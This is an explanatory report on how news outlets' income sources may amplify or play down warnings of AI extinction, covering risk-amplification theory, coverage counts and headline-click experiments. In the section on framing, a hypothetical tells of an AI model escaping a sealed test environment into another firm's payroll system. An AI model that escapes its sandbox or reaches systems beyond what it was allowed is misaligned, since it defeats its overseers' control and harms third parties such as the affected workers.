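# How Media Business Models Amplify or Play Down Warnings of AI Catastrophe

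## What does it mean for the media to amplify or attenuate a risk?

Some AI researchers and company leaders warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others in the field think the warning is overblown, or that it distracts from harm AI is already doing. Most of the public learns about this dispute from newspapers, websites, podcasts, newsletters and broadcasters. These outlets earn money in different ways, which may affect whether they present AI as an extinction threat, a source of present harm or an exaggerated story.

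What makes money, what outlets publish, and what audiences come to believe are separate questions, though they are easily confused. An editor may run a story that loses money, and a very profitable story may not change what readers believe.

### The 1988 framework

People and institutions, including the media, amplify a risk when they make it seem larger as they pass on information about it, and attenuate it when they make it seem smaller. This idea comes from *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which asked why some hazards that technical experts rate as minor cause great public concern and large economic losses. Psychologists explained such alarm by mental shortcuts, anthropologists by culture, and researchers of political controversy by clashing interests. The paper argued that each explanation was partly right and combined them in what is now called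 the social amplification of risk framework.

The process starts with a risk event, which may be an accident, a leak, or just a report that somebody has come into contact with something harmful. The event sends out signals, and their force depends partly on the event's signal value, meaning what people think it portends. A train crash that kills many people may cause little stir beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a great deal, because people see it as evidence that nobody quite understands or controls the technology and that worse is coming. An AI system that misbehaves in a test and harms nobody could have high signal value for the same reason.

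Signals then pass through "stations", the people and organisations that receive information about a risk and send it on. These include journalists, the scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, campaign groups, opinion leaders, and circles of friends and colleagues. A station takes in only a fraction of what arrives, interprets it, attaches values to it, and sends out a new message that fits its own rules and what it thinks its audience wants.

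Selection can start well before a journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency took action on ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain, when the public was intensely worried about contaminated food and water. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and water, although it knew that leaded petrol was also releasing significant amounts of the chemical into the air. Reporters, politicians and the public therefore heard from the start about the risk of cancer from food and water, but not from air.

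Kasperson and colleagues identified four properties of information that can make a risk seem larger: its volume, how much it is disputed, how much it is dramatised, and its symbolic associations, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy. Volume can have this effect whatever the content. Repeated stories draw attention to one danger and away from others, and they doubted that reassuring statements could cancel out frightening ones even in balanced coverage. Research on genetically modified food, summarised in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently*, roughly fits this pattern. Perceived risk rose with media attention and seemed to subside with it, though people's opinion of the benefits stayed low for at least a year. When a reporter presents a dispute between experts, as good reporting often requires, the audience may conclude that nobody understands the hazard.

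Audiences' responses depend on their own values and on what their friends and political allies make of the news. These responses have further effects, such as lost sales, lower house prices, higher insurance costs, new regulation and distrust of similar technologies. The authors compare these effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated, rival French cheesemakers were at first delighted. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from every producer, fell by more than a quarter.

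Ripples can also change the physical danger. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) adds that when talk of danger leads people to refuse a vaccine, their refusals raise everybody's chance of catching the disease.

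Some evidence suggests that the process is real and fairly regular. *Social amplification of risk*, an early analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that social processes substantially shape the social and economic damage that follows an event, in ways related to the character of the hazard. British government bodies later funded a research programme on the framework. In its 2002 summary, the Environment Agency, an environmental regulator, reported that people's view of a risk shifts markedly only when three conditions are met at once: the issue touches the self-interest of many people, there is somebody to blame, and it arouses an emotion such as fear. AI extinction would seem to meet all three, since it concerns everybody, there are named companies to blame, and it is frightening. But the same research found that people react more intensely to issues closer to home, and a possible future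 catastrophe may feel distant.

### Attenuation and hidden hazards

The same process can make a risk seem smaller. The 1988 examples are indoor radon (a radioactive gas), smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are potent carcinogens found in peanut butter. The dangers were significant and the research on them was solid, yet the public took relatively little interest. Roger and Jeanne Kasperson later used the term "hidden hazards" for dangers that society overlooks in this way, even when the evidence has been published.

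Skotnes, Hansen and Krøvel (2021), in *Risk and Crisis Communication about Invisible Hazards*, use "hidden hazard" more literally, to mean one that people cannot see and often cannot touch, taste or smell. Radon is hidden in both senses. Even householders who learn that their homes have high radon levels, and how radon can affect their health, often do nothing about it.

Some attenuation is necessary because people can't worry about everything, but it does harm when the overlooked danger is serious. Kasperson and colleagues discuss the American opioid crisis as an example in their 2022 review. Before 2011, the public response stayed muted while the warning signs grew, which allowed the crisis to become a national emergency.

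Editors can attenuate a risk by leaving it out or running out of room for it, even if nobody argues that the danger is small. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, examined 271,854 US news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and found that COVID-19 depressed coverage of other risks. People who say that talk of extinction distracts from the present harms of AI are claiming that something similar happens within AI news. They may be right, but the study is weak evidence for their claim because the pandemic took over daily life for two years.

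There are reasons to expect coverage to amplify the risk of AI extinction and reasons to expect the opposite. *The media and public risk* (Kitzinger, 2008) argues that the pursuit of audiences and the habits of journalism favour risks that kill, injure or threaten many people at once, and extinction is the extreme case. But one study in the 2022 review attributes the public's tendency to overlook systemic risks, which spread through connected systems, to psychological distance, ambiguity and distrust of the scientific assessments. All three plausibly apply to AI extinction as well.

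### Objections and replies

One complaint about the framework is that it can accommodate either outcome. Some critics say it is untestable and useful at most for describing a controversy afterwards. Kasperson and colleagues reply that it is a framework, not a theory, and is good for organising evidence and suggesting hypotheses. This seems fair, but it concedes that the framework can help researchers decide where to look in AI coverage without giving them a basis for predicting what they will find.

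A deeper objection is that the word "amplification" implies an original risk of a correct size, which the media then make seem larger. Rayner, an early critic, complained that the framework treats the experts' assessment as correct and everything after it as distortion. Skotnes and colleagues note that this is a particular problem where the science is uncertain and there is no consensus. They also cite research in which experts seemed as prone to overconfidence as lay people.

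The 1988 paper tried to avoid this problem by rejecting the division between a "true" risk and a socially "distorted" one. It suggested that public alarm can act as a corrective, since technical assessments leave out much of the damage that accidents do. Yet its own guiding question was about risks that experts consider minor, and Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, opened with the same contrast with expert assessments. Such a contrast is hard to avoid, because without a baseline nobody could say that a risk had grown or shrunk. Under the heading "Louder or Riskier?", James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* also raises an ambiguity about whether amplification increases the coverage or the risk itself.

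Busby and Duckett, whose work the 2022 review describes, propose setting aside the question of who is right and studying how people come to hold views about a risk that others contest, and how each party makes sense of the other parties' reactions. This can be done without a benchmark, but anyone judging whether newspapers give AI extinction too much or too little space still needs one.

A more modest fix is to name a benchmark each time, such as recorded harm, expert opinion or the research literature. Media then amplify a risk when they give it more prominence than it has by that benchmark, and attenuate it when they give it less. Under this definition, a newspaper can amplify a warning that turns out to be correct or attenuate one that turns out to be false.

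Another line of criticism came from the British research programme. *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed newspaper and television reporting of risk in the first half of 1999 and how the public interpreted it. It found that people actively weighed what they saw in the media against personal experience and other things they knew. The 1988 paper does not quite treat audiences as passive, since it counts every recipient as a station that may turn the signal up or down, but its image of a signal passing down a line makes it easy to think of them that way. The 2022 review notes that researchers have put more effort into measuring coverage than into clarifying how it influences perception.

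The study's other criticism is more relevant to business models. HSE concluded that the framework could not fully explain the effects of plural media, meaning many kinds of outlets with different relationships to their audiences. *After amplification* (2003), a chapter by researchers at Loughborough, Birmingham and Cardiff, likewise calls the media's role as a station a core, unresolved question. The 1988 list of stations has a single entry for "the news media". But when a tabloid, a public broadcaster and a trade newsletter receive the same report, one may amplify the risk while another plays it down.

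Later revisions partly address this. In 2022, Kasperson and colleagues added social media to the list of stations, citing a study in which it amplified a risk among some audiences while attenuating it among others. They also note that platforms profit from topics that provoke moral outrage, and they wonder how "social" amplification still is when a platform's engineers decide what people see. Reach is also a poor measure of amplification. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that a message can spread further on social media without a corresponding increase in amplification.

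### A danger with no accident record

For most hazards, a researcher can start by comparing the number of deaths from each cause with the number of stories about it. Human extinction has no death record and never could have one, because nobody would be left to compile it. By this measure, even one article about AI extinction is amplification, whether the danger is enormous or nil, so the comparison cannot show whether the coverage is excessive.

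Calculation does not help much either. Technical analysts usually define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences. Take a world of eight billion people. If the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths; if it is one in ten, the expected toll is 800 million. No accident statistics exist to decide between these figures, and they differ by a factor of a thousand. (The calculation also leaves out future generations, whom some people would want to count.)

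That leaves expert opinion and the research literature. Using expert opinion means choosing among the people who build AI systems, academic computer scientists, professional forecasters and specialists in risk, who differ in their knowledge and interests. The number of research papers on a danger depends on funding and fashion as well as on the danger itself. Suppose, to invent some figures, that one in ten of a newspaper's AI stories is mainly about extinction. The newspaper is attenuating the risk if the benchmark is a survey in which a quarter of experts call extinction their greatest worry about AI, but amplifying it if the benchmark is the research literature and only one AI paper in fifty deals with extinction.

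Bryce and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing risk news with other risk news. They sorted their articles into seven categories, such as health and technology, adjusted for seasonal patterns and long-term trends, and found 237 days of abnormally heavy coverage. A story had to have at least two such days within a 30-day period, with at least 15 articles on each, to count as a major event. Only 14 events qualified. The method is good at finding surges and requires no judgment about how dangerous anything is, so it cannot show that a surge was unwarranted. It would also miss a danger that gets steady coverage or none.

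### Three framings of one event

Coverage also differs in how it presents AI. Suppose an AI company reports that, during a safety test, its model got out of a sealed test environment and into another firm's payroll system. The headline "Escaped AI Is a Rehearsal for Our Extinction, Scientists Warn" would be extinction framing, which presents AI mainly as something that could kill or permanently disempower humanity. "AI Raids Payroll Files of 4,000 Workers" would be near-term-harm framing, which presents AI mainly through harms already occurring or close at hand, such as job loss, fraud, bias or energy use. "Great AI Escape Was an Unlocked Door and a Press Release" would be dismissal, which presents AI, or warnings about it, as exaggerated.

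An accurate article could run under any of these headlines. The categories also overlap. A columnist who writes that extinction is hype and that the real problem is layoffs dismisses one danger to draw attention to another, so anyone counting such articles has to classify them by their main emphasis. Plenty of AI news, such as stories about product launches or share prices, fits none of the three categories.

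Coverage that dismisses a risk may still amplify it. If the volume of coverage can amplify a risk whatever the content, a newspaper that runs ten columns mocking the extinction warning may leave some readers more worried than before. Ignoring the warning would be a better way to make the subject fade.

### Where the money comes from

The opioid study in the 2022 review found that the framework puts little emphasis on economic incentives, and recommended using economic theory and direct evidence to study them. Media organisations and independent creators have four main kinds of income. Advertisers pay for attention, often according to how many people see or hear an item, so each extra reader of a story can bring in money. Subscribers pay for continued access to a publication, which rewards whatever persuades people to join and stay. Sponsors pay to have their names attached to a podcast, newsletter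 or event, and may care as much about who is in the audience as about its size. Philanthropists and governments typically fund a body of work in advance, through grants, licence fees or taxes. That money depends less on how one story performs than on whether the funder still thinks the work is worthwhile. Many outlets combine several of these sources, and a newspaper may sell a reader a subscription while also selling that reader's attention to advertisers.

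## How much AI news is about extinction?

Little AI news is about extinction, according to existing counts. In the largest count, which covers January 2022 to October 2024, fewer than 3% of AI articles raised the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or escape human control. The estimate has serious weaknesses, including the omission of many paywalled newspapers. There seems to be no published equivalent for 2025 or 2026.

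### Three articles in a hundred

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, for English-language articles containing any of 41 keywords. The search returned about 1.2 million links. They kept only links from national news outlets with a political rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources, and dropped satire, conspiracy sites and other questionable sources. That left 163,314 links, from which their software could retrieve 42,853 articles, published by 168 outlets in 27 countries.

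GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, did most of the reading. It first picked out the articles that described any effect of AI, good or bad. It then summarised each negative effect in a sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Finally, it put each summary into one category of risk. An article counted once in each category its summaries fell into, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

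The researchers reported results for the six broad categories in which the model caught at least 70% of the cases that human coders found. The last column below converts their figures into shares of all 42,853 articles.

| Category of risk | Typical content | Share of articles reporting a harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election interference | 50.6% | 19.3% |
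| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, bias, copyright | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, hate speech, weapons instructions | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy, water, mining | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Existential risk came up in 7.24% of the 16,312 AI articles that reported a harm, or about 1,180 articles. Most AI articles reported no harm, so those 1,180 make up about 2.8% of all 42,853 AI articles. Quoting the 7% figure as a share of all AI news overstates it by a factor of more than two and a half.

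Even the 2.8% depends on what counts as AI news. The keywords included "virtual reality", "driverless car" and "speech recognition". A narrower list would probably have given a higher share, since few stories about virtual reality discuss human extinction.

The existential category is also looser than extinction framing. One sentence about existential risk in a long article about regulation was enough for the article to count. A column that mocked the extinction warning probably counted too, because the model was asked to list the harms an article mentioned, whatever the columnist thought of them. Articles mainly about extinction are presumably rarer. But the category also leaves out some possible catastrophes. For example, a story about chatbots helping somebody build a biological weapon was counted under content safety.

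Allaham and colleagues concluded that existential risk is a small but not negligible part of AI news, and that the press cares more about harms people can already see than about public figures' warnings of superintelligence. They were more puzzled that the environment got almost no attention, despite the heated politics of climate change.

### What left and right mean by AI safety

Among articles that reported a harm, existential risk came up in 9.1% of those from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. Regional differences were similarly small. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share, at 9.0%, North America had 6.7%, and Africa had the lowest. The share was 23.1% for right-biased outlets in Oceania, but the sample included very few of their articles. The overall gap between right and left may partly reflect the outlets' countries, which the comparison does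 not adjust for.

A second study by the same team suggests that coverage also differs by country, which these percentages don't show. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied much the same method to the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period, and found 12,385 articles that reported a harm. This time the categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk under seven main headings. Stories about extinction fall under a broader heading, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which came up in 21.4% of the Israeli articles and 20.0% of the American ones, the highest shares in the six countries.

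Only part of that fifth of the coverage was about extinction, because the AI system safety category also includes ordinary weaknesses in chatbots. When left-biased American outlets wrote about system safety, they tended to mean these weaknesses, such as ChatGPT's lack of a moral compass and how easily users get round its guardrails. Right-biased outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind or people losing control of their civilisation.

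Other categories split in a similar way. In the discrimination category, right-biased outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-biased outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour.

The researchers gave examples of this but did not count how many articles took each position. Only 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles, about 460, came from right-biased outlets. Still, the pattern fits the first study, and it is a reason to distrust any count of "AI safety" stories that does not define the phrase.

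### Closer readings

Software can sort tens of thousands of articles, but only crudely. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students hand-coded 208 articles with AI as a central topic from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to the existence of humanity. A broader category, covering unforeseen risks or AI as a runaway train, included 9% of the articles. By far the most common complaint, mentioned in 53%, was that AI did not work well enough.

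Mass unemployment also got little attention. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned it, although it had been a prominent prediction in the 2010s. The social harms covered were problems of power and regulation (27%), bias and inequality (25%), and surveillance (20%). Part of the explanation may be that newspapers write about the present, which was the focus of 90% of the articles. Only five were mainly about the future, and four of those emphasised benefits. The word "superintelligence" hardly ever appeared, and writers who used it were usually criticising the idea.

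The Wall Street Journal presented the benefits as outweighing the drawbacks in 58% of its articles, compared with 38% in The New York Times and 29% in The Washington Post. Articles were more positive when the only people quoted had a stake in the product.

Coverage seems to have become more anxious after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after the release, using software that recognises the kind of situation a sentence describes. The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Sentences in which somebody gives a warning became about three times as common, and AI featured in almost 82% of them. But the method does not separate warnings about extinction from warnings about fraud or cheating in exams.

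Nguyen's *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles that 15 English-language outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East published between 2022 and 2024. A program grouped the articles by topic, and the researchers labelled the groups. Technology as business was the dominant theme in every region. The secondary theme was risk and ethics in Europe and North America, but education, applications and industry in Asia.

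The study doesn't report what share of articles were about extinction. It tests whether journalists write about chatbots as if they had minds, which might make an AI takeover easier to imagine. Of the 1,631 articles mainly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, 45.5% presented the models as acting on their own, but only 8.8% credited them with something like human thought.

Nguyen's figures also give a sense of proportion. AI articles made up 0.9% of The New York Times's output. If 2.8% of those touched on existential risk, that would be about one article in every 4,000 the paper published. (The sum combines two different samples, so it is only a rough guide.)

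Counts of harms can also miss how the news conveys danger. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their research, journalists at all three papers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. They also tended to present AI as unavoidable, while leaving open where it would lead. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, and that the papers should have given more space to people who want to resist AI. A comparison with nuclear weapons may take up only a line and go uncounted, but the 1988 framework listed the mushroom cloud among its examples of symbols that can make a risk seem larger.

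Older research also suggests that the press mostly treats AI as a business story. A 2018 study of British news found that nearly 60% of articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Fast and Horvitz's 2017 study of 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times found a consistently optimistic tone, according to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024). *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports that the same study also found growing concern about losing control of AI, so the worry appeared in the newspaper years before ChatGPT.

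### How far to trust the numbers

To check GPT-4o's work in the 27-country study, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of its summaries by hand and classed 38 as existential risk. GPT-4o had put 36 of those 38 in the same category, along with about 12 that the researchers classed differently, for a total of about 48. If it made mistakes at the same rate throughout, existential risk would account for closer to 5.7% of articles reporting a harm and 2.2% of all AI articles. This correction is rough because 38 examples are very few and an error rate for summaries does not apply exactly to articles.

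The instructions to the model, printed in an appendix to the paper, also contain a mistake. They define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, which is almost word for word the definition of a different category. The model still caught 36 of the 38, so probably either the mistake is only in the printed version or the model relied on the category's name rather than its definition.

The missing articles are a bigger problem. The researchers retrieved only 26.2% of the articles they wanted for the first study and 17.5% for the second. The rest had disappeared from the web or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages, and neither paper gives separate figures for the two causes. Subscription-funded publications were therefore more likely to drop out of the sample than advertising-funded ones. This bias would be a minor problem for many purposes, but it nearly disqualifies the studies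 as evidence about business models.

If the articles missing from the first study raised existential risk half as often as the retrieved ones, the share for the whole set would be about 1.7%. If they raised it twice as often, the share would be about 4.8%. Extinction would be a small part of AI news in either case. These studies don't show whether subscription newspapers cover it more or less than free websites do. The three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues examined all sell subscriptions and hardly mentioned it, but that coverage predates ChatGPT.

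Both large studies also cover only English-language articles. In the first, 43% of the articles came from American outlets and none from Latin American ones. Magalhães and Smit's research fills a little of this gap by covering Dutch and Brazilian newspapers, but it gives no percentage to compare with those in the large studies.

### Coverage since 2024

The samples in both large studies end in October 2024, nearly two years before the burst of coverage in September 2026. No one seems to have published a figure for the share of AI news in 2025 and 2026 that is about extinction.

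The closest thing to an answer comes from CARMA, which monitors the media for corporate clients. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. It tracked 16 recurring narratives, including "AI as an existential threat", but did not report what share of coverage that one received. The existential threat narrative ranked below the top four, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race.

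AI coverage did become more negative. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes the firm's earlier analysis of 12,000 articles from 2025, in which 57% of coverage was positive and 13% was negative. By the first half of 2026, 47% was positive and 28% was negative. Coverage of extinction does not seem to have been the main cause. Loss of human oversight was the leading AI risk in the 2025 coverage, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in 2026. Sanchis attributes the negative stories to these subjects and to lawsuits, job losses and the military use of AI.

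Outside English-language media, the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that coders rated 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies as positive. But articles about business use are unlikely to contain much about extinction.

Coverage of near-term harms is easier to track. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which automatically searches the news for incidents, in which AI has done harm, and hazards, in which it could. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The number of incidents has been rising, but no faster than AI news as a whole. The monitor carries a note that incidents have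 fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation about the monitor, describes the share as stable.

### Too much or too little?

A share of 2.8% is neither high nor low until somebody chooses a benchmark. The comparison can then take the form of an amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = share of coverage ÷ share on the benchmark

A ratio above 1 means that the media amplify the risk by that benchmark, and a ratio below 1 means that they attenuate it.

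In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues compared news coverage with the research papers behind the MIT repository. Malicious use of AI came up in 71% of the papers but 31.1% of American news articles, and misinformation in 46% of the papers but 19.5% of the articles. American outlets therefore appear to play down both risks by more than half. Yet the researchers concluded that misinformation plays a larger role in the news than in the papers, because they compared rankings. Misinformation came last of the seven categories in the papers but higher in the news.

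The two methods give different results because research papers and news articles differ in how many risks they cover. The papers in the repository were written to classify the risks of AI, so they mention many, while the average news article in the study mentioned three harms. Almost any risk will look played down in the news when compared with papers meant to list them all.

AI system safety is the heading closest to extinction. Misinformation, the least mentioned heading, appeared in 46% of the papers, so AI system safety must appear in at least 46%. Its share in American news was 20.0%, at most 0.43 times its share in the papers, so by this benchmark the press plays the risk down.

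Comparing the news with a different part of the research literature reverses the answer. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) reports that Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. If these were the only such papers, and the whole academic literature on AI came to 100,000 papers, which is surely too low, existential risk would make up about 0.08% of AI research and 2.8% of AI news, a ratio of about 34. By this measure, the press amplifies the risk enormously. Both calculations could be said to use "the research literature", but the first used the share of papers about AI risk that mention a broad subject, while the second used the share of all AI papers devoted to a narrow one.

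Coverage can also be compared with public concern, but the result can depend on how a survey question is worded. In Sanchis's figures, AI systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight made up about 13% of the reasons for distrust cited in media coverage, while about 40% of the public called this a serious risk. The media percentages add up to about 100, but survey respondents could choose as many risks as they liked, so theirs add up to about 300. When the public's answers are scaled down to total 100, the public share is also about 13%, and the ratio of media share to public share is 1. Without that adjustment the ratio is 0.33, and the media would appear to play down the risk.

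Recorded harm is no use as a benchmark for coverage of extinction, and it is not much better for coverage of other AI dangers. The AI Incident Database logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. But the database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, as Booth (2026) notes in Time magazine, so using it as a benchmark would largely mean comparing media coverage with itself.

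The ratio is more useful for comparing outlets with each other, because the benchmark cancels out. Right-biased outlets raised existential risk 1.34 times as often as left-biased ones (9.1% divided by 6.8%), regardless of how large the danger really is. The same calculation could compare subscription newspapers with ad-funded websites. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, and the two large studies can't be used for it because their data leave out so many of the subscription newspapers.

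## Do frightening headlines win more attention?

Negative words win a headline slightly more clicks, but frightening words do not seem to. In the best-known experiments, words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks. This result counts against the common explanation that outlets publish warnings of AI catastrophe because fear attracts readers. However, the experiments compared headlines for the same article, so they provide little evidence about which articles editors choose to run.

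### How a headline test works

Much of the evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website that pioneered clickbait and attracted 80 million visitors in November 2013. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a single story, and they picked the most promising ones for a test. When somebody opened the homepage, software chose one of those headlines at random and displayed it. Upworthy counted an impression each time a headline appeared and a click each time a visitor opened the article. This gave each headline a click-through rate:

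click-through rate = clicks ÷ impressions

The headline with the highest rate won. People were shown a version at random, so the subject, the author and the time of day could not favour one headline over another. If the picture also stayed the same, any difference in their rates came from the wording or from luck.

One test compared four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons. The headline ending "It Still Crushed Me" had the highest click-through rate, at 1.10%. That was two-thirds higher than the lowest rate, 0.66%, for the headline ending "Incredibly Troubling About The World We Live In", even though both contain a negative word.

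### Fear words and clicks

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 Upworthy tests from January 2013 to April 2015. They kept the 12,448 tests that varied the headline, which included 53,699 headlines, 205 million impressions and 2.8 million clicks. They registered their predictions before receiving these data. They used software to count the emotional words in each headline, based on standard word lists. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful".

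For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by a relative 2.3%. The average rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%. Each positive word lowered the rate by about 1%.

The researchers also tested four emotions separately. The table shows how the odds of a click changed when the share of words expressing each emotion in a headline rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much headlines typically differ.

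| Kind of word | Predicted effect on clicks | Measured change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Increase | +1.5% |
| Positive | Decrease | −0.8% |
| Sadness | Increase | +0.7% |
| Anger | Increase | No clear effect |
| Fear | Increase | −0.7% |
| Joy | Decrease | −0.9% |

Fear words slightly lowered clicks, so the study does not support the claim that frightening words attract readers. The effect is too small, though, to show that fear drives readers away. Negative words could still raise clicks because most of them have little to do with fear. "Wrong" and "awful", for example, suggest a scandal or a disappointment more than a threat. A headline can also be frightening without using any word on the list, and Upworthy presented itself as a positive outlet, so its readers may have been unusually reluctant to click on something scary.

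Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing than for clicking. Sharing is public, unlike clicking, and people may do it to warn friends or show which side they are on. The study *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* supports the idea for negative news in general, though not for fear in particular.

The effect of negative words also varied by subject, and was strongest for stories about government and the economy. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of why psychology and the media dwell on the worst in people, cites headline tests as showing that negative words increase clicks "regardless of story content". That is true only in the sense that each test compared different headlines for the same story.

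A separate analysis of the same archive found that wording explains little of a headline's success. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the winner in each of 24,333 pairs of headlines from features such as emotional words, pronouns and length. They were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Negative words helped, but words such as "I", "me", "he", "she" and "it" helped at least as much. Headlines with "we" or "our" did worse. If that pattern holds for AI, it could put stories about extinction at a disadvantage, because extinction threatens all of us and has no obvious main character.

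A flaw in the archive came to light after both papers appeared. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reported that 22% of its tests had probably not randomized headlines properly. The likely cause was a storage system that showed everybody the same version for a while before moving on to the next. Both teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and their results held.

These findings also have less independent confirmation than they may seem to. LMU Munich's *A new take on an old adage* reports that two groups separately submitted papers on negative headlines to the same journal in the same week, with almost identical results, and then merged the papers. The match is reassuring about the calculations, but both groups used the Upworthy data. All of these findings concern one website's readers more than a decade ago.

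### What a 2.3% gain is worth

Suppose a publisher shows a headline a million times. At the average Upworthy click rate of 1.39%, it gets 13,900 clicks. Adding one negative word raises that to about 14,220, a gain of 320. If a thousand page views bring in $20 of advertising (an invented figure), the extra clicks earn about $6.40. Over a thousand such stories, that comes to about $6,400 at no added cost.

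An editor judging headlines one test at a time would struggle to notice the gain, though. The average headline in the Upworthy sample had about 3,800 impressions and 52 clicks. A negative word would add roughly one click, while chance typically moves the total by about seven in either direction. Researchers can detect the effect only by pooling thousands of tests.

The gain is also small compared with the difference between one story and another. An editor with room for one AI article might, for example, have to choose between a piece about extinction with a click-through rate of 1.2% and a piece about layoffs with a rate of 1.6%. With a million impressions, the first would get 12,000 clicks and the second 16,000. Adding a negative word to the extinction headline would raise its total to 12,276. Matching the layoffs story would take about 13 extra negative words, even if the gains compounded,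 and the average headline is only 15 words long.

If the rates were reversed, the same calculation would favour the extinction story. The 2.3% figure cannot show which rate is higher, because Upworthy tested headlines only after someone had chosen the story.

### How people react to negative news

If a bias towards negative news is a basic human response, it might still affect which stories people choose. The best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment with about 1,100 people in 17 countries, which Soroka, Fournier and Nir reported in 2019. University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* describes how participants watched seven BBC World News stories in random order while wearing finger sensors. On average, their skin conductance was higher during negative stories, a sign of arousal, and their heart rate varied more,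 which the researchers took as a sign of attention. But responses differed a great deal, and the researchers concluded that there is also a large audience for positive news.

A Dutch team repeated the skin conductance part of the experiment with 97 people and four of the original clips (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, 2024). Two clips were negative, about food shortages in Niger and a fire that destroyed a Peruvian town. The other two were about zoo gorillas returning to the wild and an 11-year-old film-maker. Skin conductance was again higher during the negative news, but the effect was less than half as large as in the original study and was not statistically significant.

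The difference between the two results could be due to chance, so this does not refute the original finding. Dubèl and colleagues point out that the original effect was significant in only nine of the 17 countries, but they still found a small effect when they combined the two sets of data. The negative clips did make people frown more, and participants rated them as much more unpleasant. However, participants rated the positive clips as more arousing, with an average of 6.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the negative ones.

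In both studies, the researchers chose what people watched. Someone who sweats during a report about a famine may still skip the next one. The Dutch team notes that unpleasant feelings can lead people to avoid the news altogether, in which case a publisher would lose readers.

### What ranking systems add

Many people come across news in a social media feed. Social media companies get most of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains, so they have a reason to show whatever keeps people on the site. Most use some form of engagement-based ranking.

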